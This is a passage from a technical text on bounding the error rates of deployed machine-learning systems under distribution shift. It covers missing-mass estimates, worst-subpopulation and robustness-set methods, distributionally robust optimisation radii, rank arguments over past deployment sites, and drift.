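An even simpler method does better in this example. The engineer lists the classes found in the first 5,000 operations and tests the list on the other 5,000. Suppose 28 of those fall outside the list: the 25 that opened a new class and 3 that repeated one of those classes. The standard upper limit for 28 events in 5,000 trials is 0.77%. This limit applies to the list from the first half, and the list from the whole pilot is at least as complete.

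| Method | 95% upper limit on the missing mass |
|---|---|
| McAllester and Schapire, two-sided | 79% |
| McAllester and Schapire, upper limit only | 9.6% |
| Bubeck and colleagues | 5.5% |
| Maurer | 1.2% |
| Second half of the pilot as a test | 0.77% |

The estimate of 0.4% is probably closer to the truth than any of these limits. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, derive a formula for the estimate's typical error in large samples. If 20 classes appeared exactly twice, the formula gives a typical error of about 0.09 percentage points. For the least favourable distribution, it would be nearly 0.8 points. These figures describe average error, so they help with planning but do not replace an upper limit.

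If the pilot sampled the customer's own operations and the developers test every class found in it, 0.77% can serve as r. With M at 5 and an error rate of 0.1% in testing, the guarantee becomes 5 × 0.1% + 0.77% = 1.27%. More than half of that comes from untested classes. The calculation counts every input from those classes as an error. This is harsh but hard to avoid, because Roos, Grünwald and colleagues found that the error rate on cases absent from the training set can differ significantly from the measured rate, even when samples are large.

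*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) points out that a missing mass of 0.4% could consist of thousands of very rare classes or a few more common ones. The paper develops limits on the probability of the most common unseen class, and a simple calculation gives a rough limit for the pilot. At most 1,000 classes can have a probability of 0.1% or more. The chance that the pilot misses a particular one of these is at most 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so the chance that it misses at least one is below 5%. We can therefore be 95% confident that every unseen class has a probability below 0.1%.

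### Only the population the pilot sampled

All these figures assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the pilot. A pilot at Dubai's airport may give a tiny missing mass for Dubai, but it contains no information about how often it snows at Oslo's. The estimate is calculated only from the pilot data, so it would be just as low if an engineer mistakenly applied it to Oslo.

A limit on the density ratio can extend the result to use that differs somewhat from the pilot. If no class is more than M times as probable in use as in the pilot, the unseen classes together are also at most M times as probable. For the customer with 20% of the tested operations, M is 5, so 0.77% becomes 3.9%. If snow occurs in use but never in the pilot population, M is infinite and the method gives no limit.

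The estimate can also be far too low when operations share the same weather, which reduced the number of independent observations in the earlier pilot example. Suppose that the 10,000 operations took place at one airport, 100 on each of 100 days, and that the day's weather alone determines the class. Every class then contains at least 100 operations, so no class appears exactly once and the Good–Turing estimate is 0%. The correct calculation counts days instead of operations, and gives 5% if 5 of the days had weather that occurred on no other day.

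### Heavy tails

More data always reduces the missing mass on average, but sometimes very slowly. After n inputs, most of the unseen classes have probabilities below about 1/n, so the remaining missing mass depends on the total probability of such rare classes. A heavy-tailed distribution has so many of them that this total is significant.

Suppose the k-th most common class has a probability proportional to 1/k^b, with b greater than 1. Classes fall below 1/n from about k = n^(1/b) onwards, and the total probability of all the classes beyond that point is proportional to

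n^(−(1 − 1/b))

If b is 2, halving the missing mass takes 4 times as many inputs, and the pilot would need 40,000 operations to get from 0.4% to 0.2%. If b is 1.25, it takes 32 times as many, or 320,000 operations. An engineer can check how quickly the estimate falls by calculating it after 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 inputs. If it hardly falls, collecting ten times as many inputs may not help much.

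A complete, finite list prevents the worst of this. In *The Missing Mass Problem*, Berend and Kontorovich (2011) derive tight limits on the average missing mass for finite and infinite sets of classes. A simple limit for K classes and n inputs follows from step 1 of the calculation above. Each class contributes most when its probability is about 1/n, and that contribution is at most 1/(2.72 · n), so the average missing mass is at most K / (2.72 · n). For 100 classes and 10,000 inputs, that is 0.37%. For the 76,416 cells in the collision-avoidance study by Stefani and colleagues, the limit at 10,000 inputs is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing, and even a million independent inputs would leave a limit of 2.8%. The engineer can calculate this limit before the pilot starts, but it covers only classes already on the list.

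*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator, including Good–Turing, can be guaranteed to be accurate in relative terms without some assumption about the distribution. For example, a class with a probability of 0.005% has a 61% chance of not appearing in 10,000 inputs. If it is the only rare class and it doesn't appear, the Good–Turing estimate is 0%, although the missing mass is 0.005%.

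A small missing mass may still matter. Abrecht and colleagues point out that rare events with severe consequences can affect safety as much as frequent, milder ones. If collisions with ground vehicles happen mainly in the unseen 0.4% of conditions, an error rate averaged over all conditions will not show it.

### How finely to cut the classes

The missing mass also depends on how the reviewers define the classes. If they split "rain" by intensity, wind direction and time of day, many more classes will contain only one operation, even though the pilot and the airports have not changed.

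Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, study this effect. Their measure extends the missing mass to classes with too few examples:

B(τ) = total probability of all classes with fewer than τ examples

When τ is 1, this is the missing mass. One of their data sets is PAMAP2, which contains public recordings from motion sensors worn on the hand, chest and ankle. They cut two people's recordings into 1,533 five-second windows, each overlapping the next by half.

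The simplest description has 14 classes, one for each activity, such as walking. Adding the tilt of the chest sensor gives 44 classes that occur in the data, and adding the intensity of movement gives 78. The blind-spot mass was higher under the finer descriptions.

The preprint's main figure is that about 95% of the probability lies in classes with fewer than five examples. It comes from two other data sets, not from the 78 classes, which would contain at most 312 windows (four each), or 20% of the data. The first contains 1,674 windows from an industry partner, which Pal and colleagues sorted into much finer classes. The second contains 275 hospital admissions, classified by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code.

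The hospital figure of 95% depends on how admissions are divided into classes. It would be 0% if all admissions belonged to one class and 100% if each had its own. With 275 admissions, 95% means that only 14 had a diagnosis that occurred five times or more, which is unsurprising for detailed codes and so few patients. The close match with the sensor data may well be a coincidence, though Pal and colleagues see it as evidence of a general property of machine-learning systems.

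The calculation also makes less use of Good–Turing than the preprint's subtitle suggests. Pal and colleagues take the observed share of each class as its probability, so classes that never appeared count as having none. With τ at 1, their method always gives 0%. Good's general formula estimates the total probability of classes seen r times as (r + 1) · f(r + 1) / n, where f(r) is the number of classes seen r times. Adding this up for r from 0 to 4 gives

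B(5) ≈ [f(1) + 2 · f(2) + 3 · f(3) + 4 · f(4) + 5 · f(5)] / n

Their method leaves out the last term, so their result for a threshold of 5 is the Good–Turing result for a threshold of 4. This makes the published figure slightly too low, by at most 5 percentage points for the hospital data.

A bigger problem is that the data do not represent deployment. In the industry partner's data, 244 of the 1,674 windows (about 15%) show someone falling, a far larger share than a wearer would spend falling in everyday use. Someone evidently collected the falls on purpose, which is sensible for training a detector, but the shares in the data are therefore not probabilities in use. The PAMAP2 figures describe two people, and neighbouring windows share half their data.

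The preprint also derives what it calls an accuracy ceiling from the blind-spot mass:

accuracy = [1 − B(τ)] · accuracy in well-covered classes + B(τ) · accuracy in the rest

This equation holds for any division of the inputs into two groups. It limits accuracy only if the model does badly in the poorly covered classes, but models often generalise to such classes. If B(τ) is 95%, and the model is 98% accurate in well-covered classes and 90% accurate in the rest, its overall accuracy is still 90.4%.

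As Pal and colleagues point out, a finer description leaves more of the probability poorly covered, so it makes sense to calculate the missing mass for several descriptions and report all the results. But a description can also be too coarse. In PAMAP2, accuracy for some activities varied with whether the sensor was on the hand, chest or ankle, so a class defined only by activity would hide an important factor.

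### When a familiar class changes inside

An unlisted factor can raise the error rate without producing a single unfamiliar class. Suppose a model reads chest X-rays, and one of its condition classes is "adult, standing, seen from the front". In the test data, 95% of the images in this class come from scanner A, where the model gets 1% wrong, and 5% come from scanner B, where it gets 15% wrong. Nobody listed the scanner as a factor. The measured error rate for the class is

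95% · 1% + 5% · 15% = 1.7%

A hospital then buys more B scanners, which now take 60% of the images, and the error rate rises to 9.4%. The missing mass is unchanged, because the class is as common as before and every image fits it. Within-class invariance failed because the mix of scanners within the class changed.

A different group of users can have the same effect. A voice assistant tested on adults may misunderstand children, even if both give the same short commands in a quiet room. Sometimes the right answer changes as well. People who search for "football results" in Manchester want different information from people who search for it in Dallas, so moving a search engine from one city to the other causes a conditional shift in a class such as "sports query, two words".

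Once someone suspects that a factor matters, the developers can estimate how much harm it could do, provided it varies in their existing data. For example, if the X-ray files record which scanner was used, the developers can recalculate the error rate for any mix of those scanners.

### The worst subpopulation

Such calculations get harder when the factor depends on other variables. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) consider hospitals that differ in how often doctors order a laboratory test. A developer could search for the patients on whom a diagnostic model performs worst, but the search might just find older patients. When Subbaswamy and colleagues ran this search on a real model, the age distribution changed substantially. The search therefore gives the wrong comparison if the next hospital has patients of the same ages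 but orders more tests.

Their method therefore divides the variables into groups. The analyst chooses immutable variables Z, such as age, whose distribution stays fixed, and mutable variables W, such as whether a doctor ordered the test. All remaining variables V keep their relation to W and Z. The data distribution factors into

P(V | W, Z) · P(W | Z) · P(Z)

and only the middle factor may change. The analyst also chooses a share s of the population. The method finds the subpopulation of that size with the highest average loss, under the condition that Z has the same distribution in it as in the full data.

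Let μ(W, Z) be the average loss for patients with given values of W and Z, and let h(W, Z) be the fraction of those patients that the subpopulation includes. The worst-case loss is

R = largest value of average[h(W, Z) · μ(W, Z)] / s, where h averages to s for every value of Z

Suppose that doctors order a test for 20% of patients in every age group, and that the model is wrong for 30% of the tested patients and 5% of the others. Its overall error rate is 10%. When s is one half, the worst subpopulation includes all the tested patients, who make up 40% of it, and the other 60% are untested. So R = 40% · 30% + 60% · 5% = 15%.

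The limit on the density ratio is the same as before, but it applies separately within each age group, so no patient type becomes more than 1/s times as common within its group.

With many variables, μ has to come from a second model that predicts the loss. Subbaswamy and colleagues split the data into parts and train this second model on all but one of them. They use it to pick out the patients with the highest predicted losses in the remaining part and correct for the difference between predicted and actual losses. They repeat this for every part and average the results. Evaluating small subpopulations requires large data sets. The second model may also smooth over a rare group with very high losses, and the method then underestimates the worst case.

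They tested it on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model's developers had data from 278,947 emergency visits to Hospital A, and held back 10,000 patients for the evaluation. Doctors at Hospital A ordered the laboratory test for 11% of patients. Doctors at Hospital B, which is in the same network and has similar patients, ordered it for 23%.

The worst subpopulation with a test rate of 23% had a share s of 0.39. The model's accuracy at Hospital B was close to the method's estimate for this subpopulation and well within the 95% confidence interval. This checks the estimate against data from another hospital, but it covers only one pair of hospitals. Only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be 97.9% accurate, and a small change in accuracy could hide many missed cases.

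Subbaswamy and colleagues knew the 23% from Hospital B's own records. Before deployment, an engineer would have to get that figure by analysing the task, for instance by reading the new hospital's guidelines on testing. The method then turns a limit on the test rate into a limit on the error rate. It can only cover variation already present in the data, as they acknowledge. Data from an emergency department contain no examples of events that happen only in intensive care, so no subpopulation of its patients can represent an intensive care unit.

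### Shifts in the odds

The worst subpopulation may also be one that could never occur. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, give an example in which doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. If s is 0.2, the method can select only healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not, so the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

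They instead describe a shift as a change in the log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability that a doctor orders the test. The analyst can change the log-odds by one amount for healthy patients and another for sick patients:

new log-odds = old log-odds + δ₀ (healthy) or + δ₁ (sick)

Raising the log-odds by 1 takes the test rate for healthy patients from 27% to 50%, and no finite change takes it to 100%. The analyst can also limit the difference between δ₀ and δ₁, so that a hospital testing more healthy patients also tests more sick ones.

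The next step is to find the most harmful shift within a chosen limit λ on the total size of δ. Reweighting the test data to imitate each possible shift works but can be slow, and a few heavily weighted examples may dominate the result. Thams and colleagues use a quadratic approximation near the original distribution:

new loss ≈ old loss + δ · G + ½ · δ² · H

For a single variable W with the same δ for everyone, G is the average covariance between the loss and W among patients with the same Z. G is positive if the model does worse on tested patients. H is the same average covariance, but with W replaced by its squared deviation from its mean. Both can be calculated from the original data.

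In the example with a test rate of 20%, G is 0.04 and H is 0.024. Raising the log-odds by 1 gives an estimated error rate of 10% + 4% + 1.2% = 15.2%, close to the exact figure of 15.1%. For an increase of 4, the approximation gives 45%, while the exact figure is 28%. The estimate is too high even for the tested patients, the group the model gets wrong most often, whose error rate is 30%. The approximation is therefore suitable for small shifts and does not by itself give a guaranteed limit.

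The main experiment used artificial images of faces so that the researchers could generate new data after each shift. A classifier predicted gender, and 31 parameters controlled how often attributes such as baldness or lipstick occurred in different groups. With λ at 2, the approximation found shifts that reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. Optimising the reweighted estimate took about 200 times as long and found weaker shifts, which reduced accuracy to 88.9%. None of 400 random shifts of the same size reduced accuracy as much as a typical shift found by the approximation.

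The result depends heavily on λ. The average drop in accuracy was 3.8 percentage points at λ = 2 and 23 at λ = 8. An engineer would struggle to justify a value such as 2 directly, because it combines 31 changes. If the changes were equal, each would move an attribute from 50% to only 59%. It is better to start from limits that someone at the hospital can check, such as a test rate of at most 40%, and convert them into log-odds.

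Thams and colleagues warn that the worst-case loss may be too optimistic and misleading if the specified shifts leave out important real-world changes. They add that their method does not immediately extend to changes in the images themselves when the attributes stay the same. For example, a new scanner may alter a patient's image without changing the recorded age, position or illness.

Developers can at least collect data so that unlisted factors vary. Abrecht and colleagues recommend recording in many real situations, because a test track or a simulator may lack details that nobody thought to specify. If the developers also record where each input came from, the site can serve as a proxy for the scanner, the staff and whatever else differs there. Suppose ten hospitals supply test data, and the true error rate for one class is between 1% and 6% at each of them. The error rate for that class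 then can't exceed 6% for any mix of these hospitals, even if nobody knows why they differ. An eleventh hospital could still have a higher rate, so the engineer needs to add a margin based on how much error rates have changed at new sites in the past.

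## Setting the allowance from shifts already observed

A developer who has installed a model at several sites can measure how much the data changed from one site to the next. The largest change so far is a natural allowance for the next site. Confidence in this allowance should depend on the number of past sites and how they were chosen.

### Guaranteeing the worst case within a radius

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is the main mathematical theory that uses such an allowance. It starts with an ambiguity set, usually all distributions Q within a radius r of P, and looks for the decision x whose worst average loss over this set is smallest:

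minimise over x: the largest average loss of x under any Q with distance(P, Q) ≤ r

In machine learning, x stands for the model's parameters. An engineer evaluating a finished model skips the minimisation and calculates only the worst case, such as the earlier 4.1% for a total variation of 0.04. The result holds only if the deployment distribution lies inside the set.

Everything therefore depends on r, which the theory mostly takes as given. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start from a known limit on the distance between the calibration data and the data in use. They write that, in practice, the limit can come from prior knowledge or additional validation data, or users can vary it to see what they give up by being more cautious.

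### Why a larger sample does not help

Many papers give a formula for the radius, but it usually covers only sampling error, the difference between a sample and the distribution it came from. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) points out that most existing guarantees for DRO need a radius that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Such a radius protects against overfitting, but a real shift does not shrink when the developer collects more training data.

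One of the formulas that Long and colleagues use shows the difference. Give each input a score, such as the size of the model's error. Suppose the scores lie in a limited range and their probability density never falls below m within it. With K independent scores, the radius

r = (1/m) · √(ln(2/β) / (2K))

is large enough to contain the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β. (Distance here means the furthest that any part of the distribution has to move.) If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, m is 1. At 95% confidence, the radius is then 0.136 for 100 scores and 0.014 for 10,000.

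If a new camera raises every score by 0.05, the radius from 100 scores happens to cover the shift, but the smaller radius from 10,000 scores does not. Collecting more data has removed this accidental protection, even though the shift is the same size.

Long and colleagues therefore add a second term, η, for the real shift. With 10,000 scores and an η of 0.05, the total radius is 0.064. If the developer knows m, the sample determines the first term, but the engineer needs another source for η.

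### The rank argument

Suppose 19 hospitals have used a model, and its developers measured the shift at each in the same way. A twentieth hospital is about to start using it. If nothing sets this hospital apart from the others, its shift is equally likely to take any rank among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. An allowance equal to the largest of the 19 past shifts therefore has a 95% chance of covering the shift at the new hospital.

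In general, with k past sites,

Pr(next shift > largest past shift) ≤ 1 / (k + 1)

The probability can be lower than 1/(k + 1) because of ties. A 99.9% claim needs 999 past sites.

The argument requires the k + 1 sites to be exchangeable, which means that every order of their shifts is equally probable. The distribution of shifts can have any shape, and developers can use any measure that they calculate in the same way at every site. The error rate is a good choice because it includes the effect of conditional shift and the engineer does not have to convert a distance into an error rate.

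However, the developers must not have trained the model on data from the 19 hospitals. Otherwise it will probably do better there than at the twentieth, and the past error rates will be too low. Distances have the same problem if P includes data from those hospitals.

A developer with many sites can ignore the few largest shifts when setting the allowance. With k sites, the next shift exceeds the j-th largest past shift with probability at most j/(k + 1), so with 99 sites, an allowance equal to the fifth largest shift covers the next one with at least 95% probability.

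The 95% applies to one new site. If m new sites start together, the chance that at least one of them shifts more than any of the k past sites did can be as high as m/(k + m). For ten new hospitals after 19 old ones, that is up to 34%. Covering all ten with 95% probability takes 190 past sites.

The 95% is also an average over all the sets of past sites the developer could have had. If sites are independent draws from one population, there is a 0.95^19, or 38%, chance that all 19 past shifts fall below the population's 95th percentile. In those cases, the largest past shift covers fewer than 95% of future sites.

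Long and colleagues discuss a stricter guarantee, which has to hold for most calibration samples instead of on average. Their numbers are for single scores, but the same calculation applies to independent sites:

| Share of future sites to cover | Past sites needed on average | Past sites needed with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 |

A developer with only ten sites could assume that shifts follow a normal distribution. The usual prediction limit is then about 1.9 standard deviations above the average for a 95% claim and 4.5 for a 99.9% claim. But ten sites provide almost no evidence about the far tail, so the 99.9% limit depends almost entirely on the assumption of normality.

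### How the choice of sites breaks the argument

If a company with 20 customers installs its system at the easiest site first and the hardest last, each new site has a larger shift than all the earlier ones. An allowance set at the largest past shift is therefore too small every time, even though the formula gives only a 5% chance of failure for the last site.

Real selection is usually less extreme but often works in the same direction. The first hospitals to try a model may be university hospitals with good equipment and an interest in the research. If a hospital drops out after a bad experience and before anyone measures the shift, the record loses one of its largest values. The next customer may also differ in a known way, such as being the first in a new country.

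The order of the past shifts offers a partial check on exchangeability. In an exchangeable sequence, the second site has a 1 in 2 chance of setting a new record, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. Counting the first site as a record, we should expect about 3.5 records among 19 sites. If there are nine, the sites have almost certainly been getting harder. A normal number of records is weaker evidence for exchangeability, because the next site may still come from a different population.

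It is safer to make the sites exchangeable by design. If 20 hospitals have signed contracts, the developer can draw lots for the order in which they start. Each is then equally likely to be last, so the argument holds for the twentieth hospital as long as the shifts don't depend on the starting date. It doesn't hold for a hospital that signs up a year later.

### Evidence from 680 replication studies

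The rank argument does not use what the engineer can learn about the new site before launch. A hospital, for example, can often supply its patients' ages and diagnoses in advance. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) investigates whether such information can indicate the size of the shift that remains unobserved.

The data come from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments. Together, the projects provide 680 studies that tested 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. One experiment tests whether people choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses.

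The leaders of the Pipeline project invited laboratories with access to populations in which they expected the original finding to hold. Many Labs 1 had no such criterion, and its laboratories volunteered. Neither project chose its sites at random.

For every pair of sites that tested the same hypothesis, Jin and colleagues treated one as the source and the other as the target. They used all the source's data but only the target participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education and political ideology. From these data, they calculated a 95% prediction interval for the target's result and checked whether the actual result fell inside it.

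Intervals that ignored distribution shift contained the result less than 95% of the time. Jin and colleagues tried two standard methods of correcting for the participants' characteristics, and both left coverage below 95%. Coverage was sometimes lower than with no correction, because the corrected intervals understated the remaining uncertainty. Jin and colleagues also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which changes in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

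Weighting each condition class by its share at the new site is the same kind of correction, and it is enough only if within-class invariance holds. The corresponding assumption failed in these experiments, even though the laboratories all tried to follow the same procedure, so within-class invariance may fail too.

### Using the visible shift to limit the invisible one

Jin and colleagues then compared the sizes of the two shifts. They split the difference between the average results at two sites into a part that the participants' characteristics explain and a remainder, the conditional shift. To make the sizes comparable, they expressed each in standard deviations:

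- The conditional shift is the size of the remainder, divided by the standard deviation at the source site of whatever the characteristics do not explain.
- For the covariate shift, they take the change in the average of each characteristic, divide it by that characteristic's standard deviation, and calculate the root mean square of the results.

Measured this way, the conditional shift was usually no larger than the covariate shift. Both shifts tended to be larger between an American site and a foreign one than between two American sites. The standardisation matters because other measures either hid the pattern or gave much wider intervals.

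The pattern leads to a simple interval for a new site:

corrected estimate ± covariate shift × unexplained standard deviation

This interval reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses in both projects. Worst-case intervals based on a Kullback–Leibler radius also reached it, but were much wider.

Jin and colleagues note that the approach applies to quantities other than experimental effects, so we can try it on an error rate. Suppose patients at a new hospital are on average 3 years older, with a standard deviation of 10 years, and the share of women rises from 50% to 55%. The standardised changes are 0.3 and 0.1, and their root mean square is 0.22. The model's error rate, corrected for age and sex, is 2%. If age and sex hardly predict errors, the unexplained standard deviation is about 0.14. The allowance is 0.22 × 0.14, or 3.1 percentage points, and adding it to the 2% gives an upper limit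 of 5.1%.

### The random-shift model

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which sites differ from one another by many small, independent changes. They divide the population into many equally probable groups, multiply each group's probability by its own random weight, and rescale so that the probabilities again total 1. This changes the average of every variable, including age and income.

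Because the weights favour no direction, every average moves by roughly the same typical amount relative to its own standard deviation, including averages of factors that nobody recorded, such as how tired the participants were. How far the recorded characteristics moved therefore shows how far the unrecorded ones have probably moved.

Under the model, random assignment is one reason the conditional shift should be smaller. Experimenters assign participants to groups with the same probabilities at each site, so the assignment adds variation to the results without shifting between sites. This added variation makes the conditional shift smaller when measured in standard deviations.

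That reason does not apply to a classifier whose errors depend only on its inputs and their right answers, because no random assignment adds variation. In the model, a measure of covariate shift that combines many unrelated characteristics will be close to the typical size of a shift. The conditional shift is a single, roughly normal draw, so it exceeds one standard deviation about 32% of the time. An engineer who accepts the model should therefore use about twice the covariate shift for a 95% claim. In the hospital example, this raises the allowance from 3.1 to 6.1 percentage points. To reach a particular confidence level in experiments, Jin and colleagues suggest a factor of 0.75 times the normal quantile, which is about 1.5 at 95%.

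They limit their interpretation of the model to settings like these projects, where people try to keep conditions the same and fail in many small ways. As a counterexample, they give a change in recruitment from university students in one study to only middle-aged participants in the next. They also exclude adversarial patterns. For a deployed system, the first exclusion covers a company that deliberately enters a new market, and the second covers a fraudster who studies a bank's detector to find the direction in which it is weakest.

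Social-science experiments are weak evidence about X-ray models or road-sign detectors, but a developer who has data from past sites can run the same test on it. For each pair of sites, they divide the conditional shift by the covariate shift. If the ratio often exceeds 1, they need a larger factor. Ten sites give 90 ordered pairs, but each site appears in 18 of them, so the pairs provide much less information than 90 independent observations would.

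Jin and colleagues similarly chose the factor from results for other hypotheses at the same sites. Coverage was close to 95%, and the intervals were almost as narrow as those based on the true ratios. A developer could do the same with records of an earlier model at the same hospitals, although this assumes the two models are sensitive to similar changes.

### The cost of a wrong radius

For a finished model, a radius that is too small produces a false guarantee, and one that is too large may keep a good system out of use. If the developers also use the radius to design the system, a wrong value can make the system worse.

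Li and colleagues split the limit on this loss into several terms. One is proportional to the distance between the deployment distribution and the edge of the ambiguity set. It falls as r grows and reaches zero once the set contains the deployment distribution. Another is the loss added by caution, which rises with r.

They illustrate this with the loss |1 − x · z|, where the designer chooses x between 0 and 1. We can think of z as a sensor reading and of x as the gain that should turn it into 1. In testing, the reading is always 1. If the reading may move by r on average (a Wasserstein radius), the worst-case loss is

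(1 − x) + r · x

For r below 1, the best choice is x = 1. For r above 1, it is x = 0, which means ignoring the sensor.

The table compares these choices with that of robust satisficing, in which the designer sets a tolerable loss instead of a radius. The method then makes the loss rise above that level as slowly as possible as the distribution moves away from P. With a tolerable loss of 0.6, it chooses x = 0.4.

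| Reading in use | Loss with r = 0.5 (x = 1) | Loss with r = 1.5 (x = 0) | Loss with satisficing (x = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

With r = 0.5, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.5 within the radius. A reading of 1.8 lies outside the radius, and the loss is 0.8. With r = 1.5, the guarantee of at most 1 holds in every row, but the loss is 1 even if nothing changes.

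Satisficing does best when the reading rises a lot, but worse than x = 1 when it falls or stays the same, so the designer benefits from knowing the direction of the shift. Li and colleagues find that DRO has the advantage when the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Satisficing can do better when the designer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size. Analysing the task may well reveal the direction. For instance, an airline that adds winter flights will get darker images.

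### Which methods certify the radius

A method certifies a radius if it proves, under stated assumptions, that the deployment distribution lies inside the set with a given probability. Many methods instead choose the radius that performs best on validation data. Long and colleagues explain that the certified radius in their formula depends on m, the lowest density of the scores, which is usually unknown. Practitioners therefore tune the radius and lose the guarantee for the true distribution.

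Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trains a neural network to choose a new radius each day for a portfolio of 20 American shares. The radius should cover the forecast error on 90% of days, but in the test period it covered only about 76%. Guo attributes the gap to the training and selection process, which gives up some coverage for better performance and a smaller radius. The portfolio still returned 26.3% a year, close to the 27.5% from a fixed radius that was almost 50% larger. These returns are good for an investor, but a radius that falls this far short of its coverage target cannot support a safety claim. Even 90% coverage of daily forecast errors would not show that the distribution of returns lay inside the ambiguity set.

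By contrast, Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, aim for a radius large enough that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution. They use held-out data to find systematic errors in a forecast. If outcomes fall below the forecast's 90% level only 75% of the time, the forecast puts that level too low. Their method uses these errors to correct the centre and shape of the ambiguity set, so a smaller radius can be enough. The theory assumes that outcomes lie in a limited range and that the calibration data are independent draws from a single distribution. The method can therefore correct a bad model of the population that supplied the data, but the correction may not hold for a hospital that contributed no data, because its distribution may differ.

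| How the engineer gets the radius | What it certifies | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for sampling error | The set contains the distribution that the sample came from | A known lower limit on the density, or a similar constant |
| The same formula plus η | The set contains the deployment distribution | η really is an upper limit on the shift |
| Correction from held-out outcomes | The set contains the true distribution of outcomes | The held-out data come from the population in use |
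| Largest of k past distances | The set contains the next site's distribution with probability k/(k + 1) | Exchangeable sites and accurately measured distances |
| Covariate shift at the new site | An interval for the result there, but no ambiguity set | Many small random changes |
| Validation or training for performance | Nothing about the deployment distribution | None |

The fourth method is the only one in the table that turns a record of past shifts into a certified radius for a new site. It works without a formula for how shifts arise, but requires more sites than most developers have.

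### What the task can add to a short history

Four past sites support only an 80% claim, and a 95% claim would need 19. Task analysis cannot make up for the missing sites, but it can reduce the part of the shift that the engineer has to estimate from past sites.

Suppose the developers of the airport sign detector have measured its error rates at four airports. Suppose also that weather records and the flight schedule for a fifth airport show that 10% of its images will come from rainy nights, a larger share than at any of the other four.

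| Airport | Share of rainy-night images | Error rate on rainy nights | Error rate otherwise | Overall error rate | Error rate with the fifth airport's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.59% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 0.2% | 0.28% | 0.58% |
| 3 | 4% | 6% | 0.1% | 0.34% | 0.69% |
| 4 | 3% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.19% | 0.39% |

The largest overall error rate so far is 0.34%, but the fifth airport is not exchangeable with the others because it has far more rainy nights. The last column adjusts for this by recalculating each airport's error rate with the fifth airport's mix of conditions, which raises the largest rate to 0.69%, about twice as high.

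The engineer can apply the rank argument to the last column. The error rates within each class must still be exchangeable between airports and must not depend on the mix. They could depend on it if airports with many rainy nights have installed better floodlights. But within-class invariance no longer has to hold exactly, because the differences between the four airports show how far it tends to fail.

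Each airport should have a single combined score. If the engineer instead took the largest error rate separately for each class, each of the two limits could fail with a probability of 1 in 5, and the engineer could claim only 60% instead of 80%.

The task can also show where a shift will occur. *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) divides the possible inputs into regions and gives each region its own limit on how far probability may move. Suppose the fifth airport has different floodlights, which change the brightness of night images by 50 levels on average. If 20% of images are taken at night, the average change over all images is 10 levels. A single radius of 10 would also allow a distribution in which every daytime image changes by 12.5 levels, although the floodlights are off during the day. Separate limits for day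 and night images let the engineer rule this out. Papagoudis and Boskos choose the limits by simulation, so that the set of allowed distributions contains the true one in a chosen share of cases from a given class of distributions. They leave a mathematical guarantee for finite samples to later work, so the engineer still has to justify each limit.

The engineer still needs a separate allowance for conditions that occurred at none of the past sites. If it never snowed at the other four airports but 2% of the images at the fifth will show snow, the engineer has to add up to 2 percentage points to the limit or switch the detector off when it snows.

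Switching the detector off can also make up for a short record. If the system reliably turns itself off on rainy nights, the largest remaining error rate in the table is 0.2%. The rank argument still supports only an 80% claim, but that claim no longer covers rainy nights, which caused most of the errors.

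## Change over time and change the system causes

An allowance based on past sites covers the shift present when the system is first deployed at a new site. The system may then run for years while its surroundings change, and it may cause some of those changes itself.

### A limit on the rate of drift

The drift rate D is the most that the deployment distribution can change in one month, measured in total variation. The total change cannot exceed the sum of the monthly changes, so after m months the distribution is at most mD from where it started. If D is 0.5%, the limit after a year is 6%, and a model that started with an error rate of 0.1% is guaranteed an error rate of at most 6.1%.

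This guarantee can also cover conditional shift if D limits the change in the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers, because a model's errors are a set of such pairs.

The drift period starts when the developers collect the test data. If the system reaches its first customer eight months later, drift may already account for 4 of the 6 percentage points. The engineer can also use the calculation to set a maximum age for the test data. If the safety case allows 2 percentage points of drift, the data must never be more than four months old.

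The distribution moves the full mD only if every month takes it further in the same direction, but many changes reverse themselves. In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) construct an extreme case in which the right answers for two small groups of inputs keep flipping. The distribution moves by the same amount at every step but is never more than one step from its latest position. An engineer who can show that a change is purely seasonal can therefore replace mD with the largest difference between two seasons.

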